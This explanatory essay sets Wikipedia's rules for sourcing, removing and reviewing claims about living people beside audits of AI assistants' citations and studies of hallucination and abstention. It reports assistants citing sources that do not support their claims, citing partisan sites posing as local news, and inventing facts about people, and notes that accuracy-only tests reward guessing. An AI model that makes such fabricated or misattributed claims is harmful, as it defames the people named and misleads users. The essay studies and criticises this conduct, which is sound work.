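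The list is also very short. Yang and Colavizza counted more than 1.5 million different domains in Wikipedia's citations, but a source gets a rating only after editors have repeatedly argued about it. On English Wikipedia, those are presumably publications that English-speaking editors read. A regional newspaper in Nigeria or Indonesia may never come up, in which case the list can't help an editor check a claim about a local official there. Baigutanova and colleagues considered filling such gaps with outside ratings, but found that the existing ones were tied to particular countries or too narrow in subject.

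Neither of their scores shows whether a cited source actually supports the sentence. Audits of assistants have concentrated on that question.

### What audits of assistants' citations have found

An answer drawn only from training has no source to put through Wikipedia's tests, so these audits mainly concern retrieval.

For the BBC and European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. They found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the 2,709 answers they rated, such as a claim that the cited page didn't support or an answer with no source at all. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The journalists had asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material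 where possible, which may have led Gemini to credit broadcasters with things they hadn't reported, so ordinary users might see fewer problems of that kind. Reviewers at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, described many of the references as "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research without supporting the claims.

Some of the worst answers concerned individuals. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Perplexity also named five of his children without a source. CBC's reviewer noted that information about his family has only ever been public as rumor. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment and linked to an unrelated newspaper video. Perplexity found nothing about the salute on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had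 not made one. A Wikipedia editor who treated missing coverage as a denial would also be inventing a claim.

In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues measured separately whether an assistant chose a suitable source and whether it represented the source faithfully. They asked ten models 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and examined 761,495 citations. A language model scored the citations, and its scores closely matched those of human annotators on a sample. It rated 30.6% of the citations as misrepresenting the page and 27.1% as pointing to the wrong type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source 8% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, while Claude Haiku chose an unsuitable source 30.1% of the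 time and misrepresented 12.3%. Newer models have appeared since, and the questions were mostly about expert subjects such as medicine and programming, so the rates for questions about people could be quite different.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, mostly cite credible pages, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one in nine of their claims lacked support. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of these unsupported claims were fabricated and the rest had no citation. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages. Under Wikipedia's rules, that would not justify a combined claim that none of the pages makes, just as an editor can't combine two newspaper reports to accuse Roe.

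Oumi, an AI startup, tested the same product in late 2025 and early 2026, using automatic judges and adjusting for their error rates. The Miami Herald reported that about nine in ten overviews were accurate. But among the accurate ones, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Oumi counted whole answers rather than individual claims, which could explain why its figure is so much higher than one in nine. If each claim independently had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims would have a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

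A good source doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, AI judges calibrated by experts scored 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one factual error, compared with 9% for ChatGPT. In one answer, Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. A link to NPR's report would have passed every test of the publication's quality, but the report would not have supported Claude's statement.

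Before the 2026 midterm elections, assistants also cited sites that only looked like edited newspapers. NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, examined 168 answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of them cited at least one partisan site posing as local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT cited a network of such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT did so in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that one of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. That candidate was also the only subject of a second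 site, which published opinion articles, so a program that counted web addresses would have treated the two sites as separate sources.

### Which tests software can run

A retrieval system could run parts of Wikipedia's procedure on every answer, but most of the tests also involve some judgment.

| Test | What software can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be challenged | Whether a sentence contains a quotation or mentions a crime | Whether a harmless-looking detail would upset this person |
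| Inline citation | Whether the sentence has a link and the link works | Whether the page supports the whole sentence, about the right person |
| Published and edited, and not a tabloid | The site's rating on a list | Unrated sites and imitations of newspapers |
| Secondary source | Addresses of courts and public registers | Whether a news report interprets a record or just reprints it |
| Written by the subject | Whether the account is verified | Whether the material is self-serving |
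| Several sources | The number of publishers and any copied text | Whether each one did its own reporting |

Looking up a rating is the easiest of these to automate. NewsGuard announced in May 2026 that its ratings now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. Blocking court records is nearly as simple, but the system would have to apply the block only to questions about people. In Seo and colleagues' study, GPT-5 had few unsuitable sources partly because it took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions. That preference makes sense for a medical question, but it might lead an assistant to cite a court file about a private person, which Wikipedia forbids.

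Programs can also check whether a page supports a sentence, though they make mistakes. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical AI Overviews, human coders and a checker built by Oumi disagreed on 19 statements in the comparison sample. In 16 of them, the humans found support that the checker had missed. This is the safer kind of mistake for claims about people, because an assistant relying on the checker would more often drop a true statement than let a false one through. The checker also needs a cited page to check against, and it could score only about half of the study's 24,060 statements.

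Assistants now show some of the judgment that the other tests require. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. Asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Meta AI, however, wrongly credited a claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, when it came from a video impersonating the magazine. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims even after it had published articles on them, so an answer may not reflect a good source even when one exists.

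These tests are hardest to apply to low-profile people. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, NPR reported. Online sources about many private individuals fit that description. A search for a shopkeeper may turn up a court docket, an angry review and a neighbor's post, and Wikipedia's rules would not let an editor use any of them.

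## Leaving a claim out when in doubt

Wikipedia's editors are supposed to leave out contentious claims about living people when the evidence is weak, such as an accusation against a shopkeeper supported only by a court docket and an angry review. If someone has already added the claim, editors are supposed to delete it first and discuss it afterwards. With other doubtful statements, they often leave the text in place and add a "citation needed" tag, which invites others to find a source.

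### How a removal works

Suppose an article says that Maria Roe, the invented council member, took money from a developer, and the only source is a personal blog. Any editor can delete the sentence without asking permission or looking for a better source. Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy requires editors to remove immediately any contentious claim that fails its sourcing tests. The editor can leave a standard notice on the talk page explaining why the sentence was removed and what would allow it back.

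Someone may then restore the sentence. Wikipedia normally forbids an editor to undo other people's changes to a page more than three times in 24 hours, because otherwise two people could reverse each other all day. Removals of badly sourced contentious claims about living people don't count toward this limit, but restorations do. An editor could therefore delete the claim about Roe a fifth time, while the person who kept restoring it would risk a block. However, editors often disagree about which removals qualify. The policy advises them to take such fights to a noticeboard for problems with biographies instead of relying on the exemption.

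The burden of proof is on whoever wants to restore the deleted sentence. The editor who removed it doesn't have to show that it is false, which could be impossible, since Roe can hardly prove that she never took any money. An editor who wants to restore the sentence without significant change first needs consensus (general agreement in a discussion). If an editor has repaired the sentence, for example by citing two newspapers that investigated the payment, others judge the new version on its merits.

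Editors usually remove a doubtful sentence and keep the article. They delete a whole page only as a last resort, mainly when it consists of unsourced attacks and has no acceptable earlier version. Editors should not re-create a deleted page without consensus.

### "Zero information"

The rule goes back to two messages that Jimmy Wales sent to a Wikipedia mailing list in May 2006, two months before the living-persons page became a policy. Both had the subject line "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information", and the policy still quotes them in a footnote. On May 16 Wales wrote of unsourced information, "It should be removed, aggressively, unless it can be sourced." He thought this applied to all information, but particularly to negative information about living people.

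Three days later, Wales addressed unsourced statements that would be libelous if false and that look suspicious enough for an editor to want to tag them as needing a citation. He wanted editors to delete such statements instead and raise the matter on the talk page. A tag does little to protect Roe, because readers still see the claim that she took a bribe.

An assistant does much the same if it says that Roe "may have" accepted money but it can't confirm this. Under Wales's reasoning, it should leave the claim out. If the user has already raised the accusation, the assistant can say that it found no reliable report of it.

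When an assistant leaves out a claim, however, the omission affects only that answer. The next user may still get the claim unless the company installs a blunt measure such as a name block, a filter that stops the assistant from producing a particular person's name.

### What administrators can do

If a violation is clear, administrators may lock an article or block an editor who keeps restoring a bad claim, even if they have been editing the article themselves. Otherwise, they should ask an administrator who isn't involved.

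In June 2008 the Arbitration Committee tried to strengthen these powers by authorizing administrators to use "any and all means at their disposal" to make every article comply with the policy, according to The Signpost's *BLP enforcement* (2008). After a warning, administrators could ban an editor from all biographies of living people or block the editor for up to a year. Many editors objected that the committee was making policy, which is the community's job. One of them, WJBScribe, summarized the committee's logic as "We must do something. This is something, therefore we must do it." FloNight defended the measure as a restatement of existing rules with some added safeguards, such as a central log. More than a week after the case closed, no administrator had cited the new power.

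By 2024 the committee had designated all biographical content about living or recently deceased people as a contentious topic. Administrators enforce Wikipedia's norms more strictly in contentious topics and have extra authority to stop disruption. They can use that authority even in an article that has never had a dispute.

### The 2010 dispute over unsourced biographies

The removal rule applies to individual claims, and editors argued for years about whether to treat whole articles the same way. In April 2007, during the debate over Daniel Brandt's article, Wales suggested reversing the default in deletion discussions, so that a biography of a living person would be deleted unless editors agreed to keep it. The editor SlimVirgin formally proposed this soon afterwards, without success, and again in April 2008, as The Signpost (2008) recounts. The policy now includes a much narrower version.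 If a relatively unknown person has asked for deletion and the discussion reaches no rough consensus, the administrator who closes it may delete the article.

Many Wikipedia biographies had no sources. In April 2007 a volunteer compiled a list of more than 16,000 articles on living people that did not fully cite their sources, The Signpost reported. By January 2010 the category for biographies of living people with no references contained roughly 50,000 pages. The two counts used different criteria, so they don't show how fast the problem grew.

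That month an administrator called Rdm2376 began deleting such articles without discussion, choosing ones that nobody was watching and nobody had edited for at least six months. Others joined in, including Scott MacDonald, who deleted articles that had lacked references for three years or more. According to The Signpost (2010), one administrator blocked Rdm2376, a second lifted the block, and a third reimposed it, then lifted it because the matter had gone to the Arbitration Committee. Wales told MacDonald that he supported him.

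The committee received 76 statements and decided by motion, without a full case. It found the deletions a reasonable use of administrators' discretion and commended the people responsible, but urged them to be "less chaotic". It reminded those who had tried to stop the deletions that enforcing the living-persons policy takes precedence over "mere procedural concerns". It also declared an amnesty for anyone who had overstepped the rules and recommended a community-wide consultation.

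Opponents reasonably pointed out that an article can lack sources and still contain nothing contentious, such as a stub that gives a footballer's team and position, and that the removal rule had only ever covered contentious material. Some thought editors should delete an article only after looking for sources and finding none. In the consultation, an editor called Power.corrupts wrote that unsourced contentious information was the real problem, "not unreferenced articles". *Phase I*, the closing summary of the first round, adds that expectations had risen over the years and that long-serving editors had no simple way to find the old articles they now had to fix.

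In Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/Biographies of living people* (2010), participants voted 66 to 6 for a statement that summary deletion of old articles was "particularly reckless". They voted 64 to 48 for a proposal to give editors two days to find references before an article was deleted. The Signpost (2010) reported in February that Risker, who closed the round after more than a hundred proposals and statements of opinion, had found a "surprisingly clear consensus" for a special deletion process with a deadline. After a second round, volunteers worked out the details in the Sticky Prod Workshop.

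Under the resulting rule, a biography of a living person must have at least one source that supports at least one statement about the person. If it has none, any editor can tag it for deletion. Nobody may remove the tag without adding a reliable source, and if no one has added one after seven days, an administrator may delete the article. This rule is easy to satisfy. One citation for Roe's seat on the council would save an article full of unsourced accusations, though editors would still have to remove those accusations under the older rule.

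The deadline applies only to articles created after March 18, 2010, according to an editor on Wikipedia's talk page about proposed deletion of biographies of living people. Volunteers organized by subject worked through the existing backlog. In the five weeks to December 4, 2010, they reduced it by 2,853 articles, or 12.5%, according to The Signpost (2010). That implies about 20,000 remained, down from roughly 50,000 in January. The group working on the Olympics cut its share from 496 to 77.

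The backlog shrank by more than half in under a year, mostly without the mass deletions that had started the argument. But the totals don't separate articles that gained a source from those that administrators deleted or that had wrongly carried the "unreferenced" tag. The December total also comes from figures for more than 600 subject groups, so it may miss articles that no group had claimed.

### What removal costs

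Some of what editors remove is true and important. Nobody seems to have measured how much, partly because people notice a missing sentence less than a false one. The rule can also help people with something to hide. If a politician's supporter deletes a damaging but accurate passage and calls the source poor, whoever wants it back has to defend it.

In a survey from early 2010, the On Wikipedia blog contacted the subjects of 26 randomly chosen biographies and got answers from 15, according to The Signpost. Eleven considered their article at least somewhat fair and accurate, and four found it significantly inaccurate or unfair. The sample is tiny and included articles with sources, but if unsourced biographies were similar, deleting them all would have removed some harmful articles and a larger number of mostly accurate ones.

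The losses also depend on where someone lives. In an interview The Signpost published during the dispute, two volunteers who wrote about Singapore said citations were hard to find. The country's main English-language newspaper restricted most of its website to subscribers, and even its free articles expired after a while. One of them, Hildanknight, complained that other editors sometimes nominated articles on notable Singaporean topics for deletion without searching for sources. A rule that treats missing citations as grounds for removal will cause greater losses where citations are hard to get.

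In "Articles for Deletion" discussions, editors mainly debate whether a subject is notable enough for an article, not whether a particular claim has a good source. In *Survival of the Notable*, Huq and Ciampaglia (2024) studied gender in these discussions from January 2001 to November 2023. They took each subject's gender from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, and limited the analysis to men and women because other labels were too rare for reliable statistics.

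The study used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to measure how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here it measured how long a biography existed before someone nominated it for deletion. The model also covered several competing outcomes of a nomination, such as deletion, a merger into another article, or a redirect to one. Earlier studies had mostly compared how often editors nominated or deleted articles, which doesn't account for how long an article had to develop first.

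Editors nominated women's biographies for deletion sooner than men's but took longer to agree on deleting them, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the discussion. They also merged or redirected women's biographies into men's more often than the reverse. An earlier study by Tripodi, which Huq and Ciampaglia summarize, covered 22,174 biographies nominated between 2017 and 2020. Women's biographies were more likely to be nominated but also more likely to survive, so editors had apparently misjudged more of the women as not notable. Worku and colleagues studied topics that interest mainly men or mainly women and found no systematic bias in the deletion decisions.

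The deletion discussions show that people can apply a general standard unevenly when they judge case by case, and the removal rule also relies on individual editors to decide what looks doubtful. But this evidence doesn't show that editors remove more true claims from articles about women. The deletion discussions include people who died long ago, and the seven-day rule for unsourced biographies is a separate process.

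### When answering is worth the risk

For an assistant, the closest equivalent to leaving a claim out is abstaining from an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who optimize for these scores end up with models that guess.

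The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proposes a scoring rule with a penalty, which test designers would state in the question itself. They first choose a confidence threshold, t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right. Its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

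Answering pays only if this is greater than zero, which is what abstaining earns. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0.

The left side expands to p − pt − t + pt. The pt terms cancel, leaving p − t > 0, so the model should answer only when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. A model with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same model's expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. At exactly 90%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

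The formula can also be solved for the right threshold, which is L/(1 + L) if a mistake does L times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A wrong date for Roe's election might do about as much harm as the right date does good, which gives a threshold of 0.5. If a false claim that she took a bribe does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 0.99. Even then, one in a hundred accusations made at exactly that level of confidence would be false, which is a lot for a system with very many users.

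Silence can also do harm, but the scoring rule gives it a score of zero. Suppose a patient asks whether a surgeon has lost his license, and withholding a true answer would do harm worth 1 point. With a penalty of 9 for a mistake, the threshold for answering falls from 0.9 to 0.8, because silence now scores −1 instead of 0. Wikipedia does the same kind of harm when it removes true claims. This harm justifies a somewhat lower threshold when the information matters a great deal, but it doesn't justify an unsupported guess.

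The user who benefits from a right answer is usually not the person a wrong answer harms. A company that sets its threshold by what users prefer would therefore set it too low for claims about third parties. Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. In a later version of the paper, they say OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

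### How often models guess about people

Language models are likely to make errors about obscure people. Kalai and colleagues show that after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, its error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should fabricate at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the training text contains no mistakes. A celebrity's birthday appears in thousands of places, but a shopkeeper may appear once, in the notes of a town meeting. Later training can reduce these errors if it teaches the model to abstain.

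In May 2025, Kalai asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot also invented three different titles for his doctoral dissertation.

Researchers have built tests of what models say about people. FActScore, from 2023, has a model write biographies, splits them into short factual statements and checks each one against Wikipedia. OpenAI's PersonQA asks questions about people, with answers that are publicly available. Both need a published record to check against, so neither reveals much about how models describe people with little or no coverage.

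Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran a more recent and broader test in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, which cover many subjects, such as when the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They then added a consistency check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows approximate results calculated from the published scores.

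| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check reduced errors for all four models, but each also gave fewer right answers. All four would therefore score lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. The percentages don't estimate how often current assistants fabricate claims about people, because newer models have replaced these four and many of the questions aren't about people. The tradeoff is likely to remain, since some questions about people have no findable answer.

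Some developers now count errors against a model's score. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's tests, uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, which is reasonable for trivia but far too low for an accusation of bribery.

Models seem better at detecting invented things than at detecting gaps in their knowledge of real ones. *HalluHard* (2026) compared questions about obscure real artworks and research papers with questions about made-up ones. Models abstained more often on the made-up items and struggled with the obscure real ones. They also abstained much more often on short questions than in long, open-ended answers. If the same is true of questions about people, the risk is greatest when an assistant writes a full biography of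 a real but little-known person.

AI models can invent answers even when they have a document to work from. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models with questions about things that didn't exist in the documents they had received. With documents of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), only seven models invented answers less than 10% of the time, even at their best settings. The best, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.19% of the questions, while 17 models did so for more than a quarter. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. The questions weren't specifically about people, but the test resembles a user uploading a long case file and asking about a neighbor who isn't mentioned in it.

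### Confidence that can't be trusted

The threshold rule works only if a model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that claims assigned 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to a set of accusations, but only 70% of them are true. With t = 0.9, it would include all of them, and its average score would be 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, which is worse than if it had said nothing.

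The four models had this problem. In another part of the 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues told them the scoring rule along with each question. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points (thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9), all four scored below zero without the consistency check. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Telling these models to be 90% sure before making a damaging claim would therefore not have been enough.

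A consistency check can make up for some of this overconfidence. It would probably have caught the invented birthdays, since the model gave a different date each time. It can't catch mistakes the model makes consistently, and Claude Opus 4.5 still answered about a fifth of the questions wrongly with the check in place. If Copilot reliably associated Martin Bernklau with the crimes he had reported on, asking it again would have produced the same accusation.

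Companies could test calibration by asking an assistant the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds and comparing the error rates. Testing it on questions about private individuals would require a collection of verified facts about them, and assembling one would raise privacy problems.

Wikipedia's rule depends on published sources, not on an editor's confidence. An editor who is certain that Roe took the money, perhaps because he saw her do it, must still remove the claim if no reliable source has published it. An assistant could likewise make damaging statements about people only when it has a suitable source, even when the model's confidence is high. Confidence would still matter in deciding whether the source supports the claim and is about the right Maria Roe, but a person or an outside program could check that decision against the source's text.

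## Catching false claims before and after readers see them

The rules on sources and removal protect Maria Roe only if somebody notices that an edit breaks them. Some of Wikipedia's checks can stop a false claim before readers see it, and the rest depend on someone finding it afterwards.

### What an edit passes through

Suppose an anonymous user tries to add the bribery claim to the article on Roe. The software first checks whether this user may edit the page. Most articles are open to everyone, but administrators can protect one that attracts trouble. Semi-protection blocks edits from people who have no account or a very new one, and full protection allows only administrators to edit. Wikipedia's protection policy also lets administrators block the creation of a particular page, which helps when someone keeps recreating a deleted attack page.

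If the page is open, automatic filters examine the edit when the user tries to save it. English Wikipedia switched these filters on in March 2009 (Aude, 2009, *Abuse Filter is enabled*). They compare every edit with patterns typical of vandalism or beginners' mistakes, such as blanking a page. Depending on the pattern, a filter can log the edit for review, ask the user to confirm it, reject it or block the user. This works well against obscenities and deleted text, but a calmly worded accusation with a footnote looks much like any other edit.

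On some pages, the edit then waits for review, and most readers still see the old version until a trusted editor accepts the new one. Everywhere else, the edit appears immediately. Bots assess it within seconds, and volunteers called patrollers check recent changes, often with software that flags suspicious ones. Patrollers mostly look for obvious damage and may know nothing about the subject.

Editors who already follow an article are the most likely to recognize a plausible falsehood in it. They add the article to a watchlist, a personal list of pages whose latest changes the software displays. Someone who has followed Roe's career might know that the bribery claim is false, or at least new. But Wikipedia can't assign anyone to watch her article, and if nobody has chosen to, the patrollers are the only check on the claim.

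Even after an editor removes a false claim, anyone can still read it in the page's history. Suppression hides an old version from the public and from ordinary administrators. The Signpost reported that English Wikipedia introduced it in 2006, after people had put administrators' phone numbers and possibly libelous statements into edits and edit summaries. Until then, an administrator who wanted to hide one version had to delete the whole page and restore all the other versions. That was often impossible without a software developer's help on pages with very long histories, which attackers often chose.

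### Why English Wikipedia reviews so few biographies in advance

German Wikipedia introduced pre-publication review in 2008 and applies it to all its articles. Edits by trusted editors appear at once, while other edits wait until a reviewer approves, undoes or improves them. Only people with accounts can become trusted, which happens automatically once they have made at least 300 edits and written at least 30 edit comments.

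English Wikipedia came close to doing the same for living people. In January 2009, vandals edited the articles on US senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy to say they had died, and Jimmy Wales urged editors to adopt review. That August, after 80% of users in a poll supported the idea, news organizations reported that Wikipedia would review changes to articles on living people.

Editors eventually tried a much narrower system called pending changes, starting with a two-month trial on June 14, 2010. The following February, they opened a discussion that lasted more than three months. Newyorkbrad, the administrator who closed it, found consensus for removing the feature from every article. According to The Signpost, he left open the possibility of bringing it back. Editors decided to restore it after another discussion in 2012. By 2021 few biographies of living people used it, and nobody was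 maintaining the software.

Administrators now apply pending changes one page at a time. Wikipedia's page on pending changes recommends it for rarely edited pages that suddenly attract a lot of disruption from new or unregistered users. Violations of the living-persons policy are among the accepted reasons for using it. In practice, an article needs a history of problems before it gets this protection, so a single false sentence in an obscure person's biography wouldn't be enough.

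Reviewers don't investigate every claim either. According to Wikipedia's page on reviewing pending changes, they can usually decide by comparing the old and new versions. They should reject any change that conflicts with the living-persons policy or contains vandalism, libel or an obvious copyright violation. A reviewer would probably reject an unsourced accusation against Roe, but might well accept a false one with a convincing citation.

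### What review prevents and what it costs

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions that had adopted the system developed for German Wikipedia, including the German one. They compared the 12 months before each edition switched it on with the 12 months after. Their method, interrupted time series analysis, tests whether a trend jumps or changes direction at a known date. In simplified form, their model is

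outcome = a + b × month + c × review + d × review × month,

where "review" is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and the months count from the date of the change. Each edition has its own b, the trend it was already following. The coefficient c measures the immediate jump, and d measures any change in the slope.

The most important outcome was the number of visible bad edits, meaning edits that readers could see and that someone later undid. Tran and colleagues measured it in standard deviations, based on how much each edition's monthly figures normally vary, so that small editions counted as much as large ones. When review began, visible bad edits fell by about 1.8 standard deviations among people without accounts, and by about the same amount among people making their first edit from a new account. Across all editors, they fell by about 1.3.

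This result is partly due to the system's design, since readers can't see an edit that is still in the queue. The measure also doesn't count false claims that a reviewer approved and nobody ever undid, which could easily happen with a well-written falsehood about a little-known person.

Tran and colleagues expected people to edit more carefully if they knew someone would check their work, but found little sign of it. They also looked for a loss of participation, and found that editing by people without accounts fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, although they considered this evidence weaker. Newcomers were slightly less likely to return. For those who had registered an account but whose first edit never appeared, the estimated return rate was 67% before review and dropped by about 2% afterwards. The study could have missed other effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

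The editions also differed more than the study assumed. Commenting on Bayer (2023), in the research review *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia*, an editor called Zache pointed out that Finnish Wikipedia, one of the 17, displays edits before reviewing them. Bayer also describes a Hungarian experiment from 2018 and 2019, in which editors stopped hiding unreviewed edits. The share of damaging edits rose by only 2 or 3 percentage points, but their number grew considerably more because people without accounts were editing more. The Hungarian editors thought vandals probably liked seeing their work in public.

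The main drawback of review is the labor it requires. German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and edits from people without accounts waited a median of two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median wait was more than 13 days. A wait that long could hurt the people whom review is meant to protect. If Roe has no account and deletes a false claim from her own article, her deletion must also wait for review, and readers still see the claim in the meantime. In April 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped installing the system on more wikis because of technical problems and the staff time it required.

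### How often volunteers catch planted errors

Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes how Alexander Halavais, an assistant professor, tested Wikipedia by adding false claims on purpose. One was that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Halavais expected such obscure mistakes to last for some time, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours. That may overstate how well volunteers catch isolated errors, because an editor who spots one suspicious edit can find others by looking up what else the same user has changed.

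In November and December 2007, the philosopher P.D. Magnus added short falsehoods to Wikipedia articles about philosophers, many of them long dead. He tried to make it hard for anyone who found one to trace the others. His paper *Fibs in Wikipedia* lists what happened to 36 of the falsehoods. Within 48 hours, volunteers had removed 15, marked 3 as needing a citation or otherwise doubtful, and left the other 18 alone. Despite his precautions, six of the removals came from two editors who each found three in a row.

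Volunteers usually caught a claim quickly or not at all. Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, gives a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent articles. Volunteers removed or marked 18 claims, 16 of them within nine hours.

Some of the successes had little to do with checking facts. One editor removed a claim that Martin Heidegger's colleagues had given him a demeaning nickname, but only because it seemed trivial. Nobody questioned an invented passage about David Hume's wrestling until after the 48 hours had passed. Then a vandal filled part of the article with obscenities, and the editor who repaired the damage noticed the passage two minutes later. Another volunteer flagged a claim that Baruch Spinoza had sold stolen jewelry but left it in the article. If Spinoza were alive, the living-persons policy would have required removing the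 claim.

Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, and Bayer quotes the details. Between July and November 2022, Magnus planted 33 of the same falsehoods, word for word, in articles on dead philosophers. He added them one at a time from various internet addresses, without citations, and removed any that lasted 48 hours. Volunteers corrected 12 of them, or 36%. That matches the adjusted 2007 figure, which presumably accounts for editors who caught several at once. English Wikipedia introduced its automatic filters between the two tests, so the filters apparently did little against plausible falsehoods.

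Magnus's tests couldn't show how long the surviving claims would have lasted. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) measured this for entire made-up articles, using 21,218 that editors of English Wikipedia had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Patrollers check 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day, and editors flagged 92% of the hoaxes within a day of that check. About 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year.

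Once a Wikipedia hoax had lasted a day, it had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. After the first check, nobody has a particular reason to look at the article again. Most of these hoaxes had few readers, but 24 got more than 10,000 views each.

Kumar and colleagues also showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without looking anything up. The participants were right only 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, because they tended to trust well-formatted articles. A computer program was right 86% of the time. It could also use evidence from outside the article, such as its creator's editing history and how often other articles mentioned the subject.

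The researchers could count only hoaxes that someone had found. They also left out false facts about real people, such as the Seigenthaler hoax, because editors have no way to tag one false fact in a mostly correct article.

### Errors that appear without an edit

An article can also become wrong without being edited, when one of its sources turns out to be unsound. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,181 citations of scientific papers that journals had retracted, or formally withdrawn, in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*. Editors had added 51.5% of these citations before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a proper warning. These problematic citations lasted a median of 3.68 years.

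The researchers counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or added a warning in the article's main text. They didn't count notices in the reference list, so a looser standard would probably have produced a shorter delay. Editors were quicker to correct citations flagged by RetractionBot, a program that adds such notices. The delay also varied by field, with a median of only 228 days in the physical sciences, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*.

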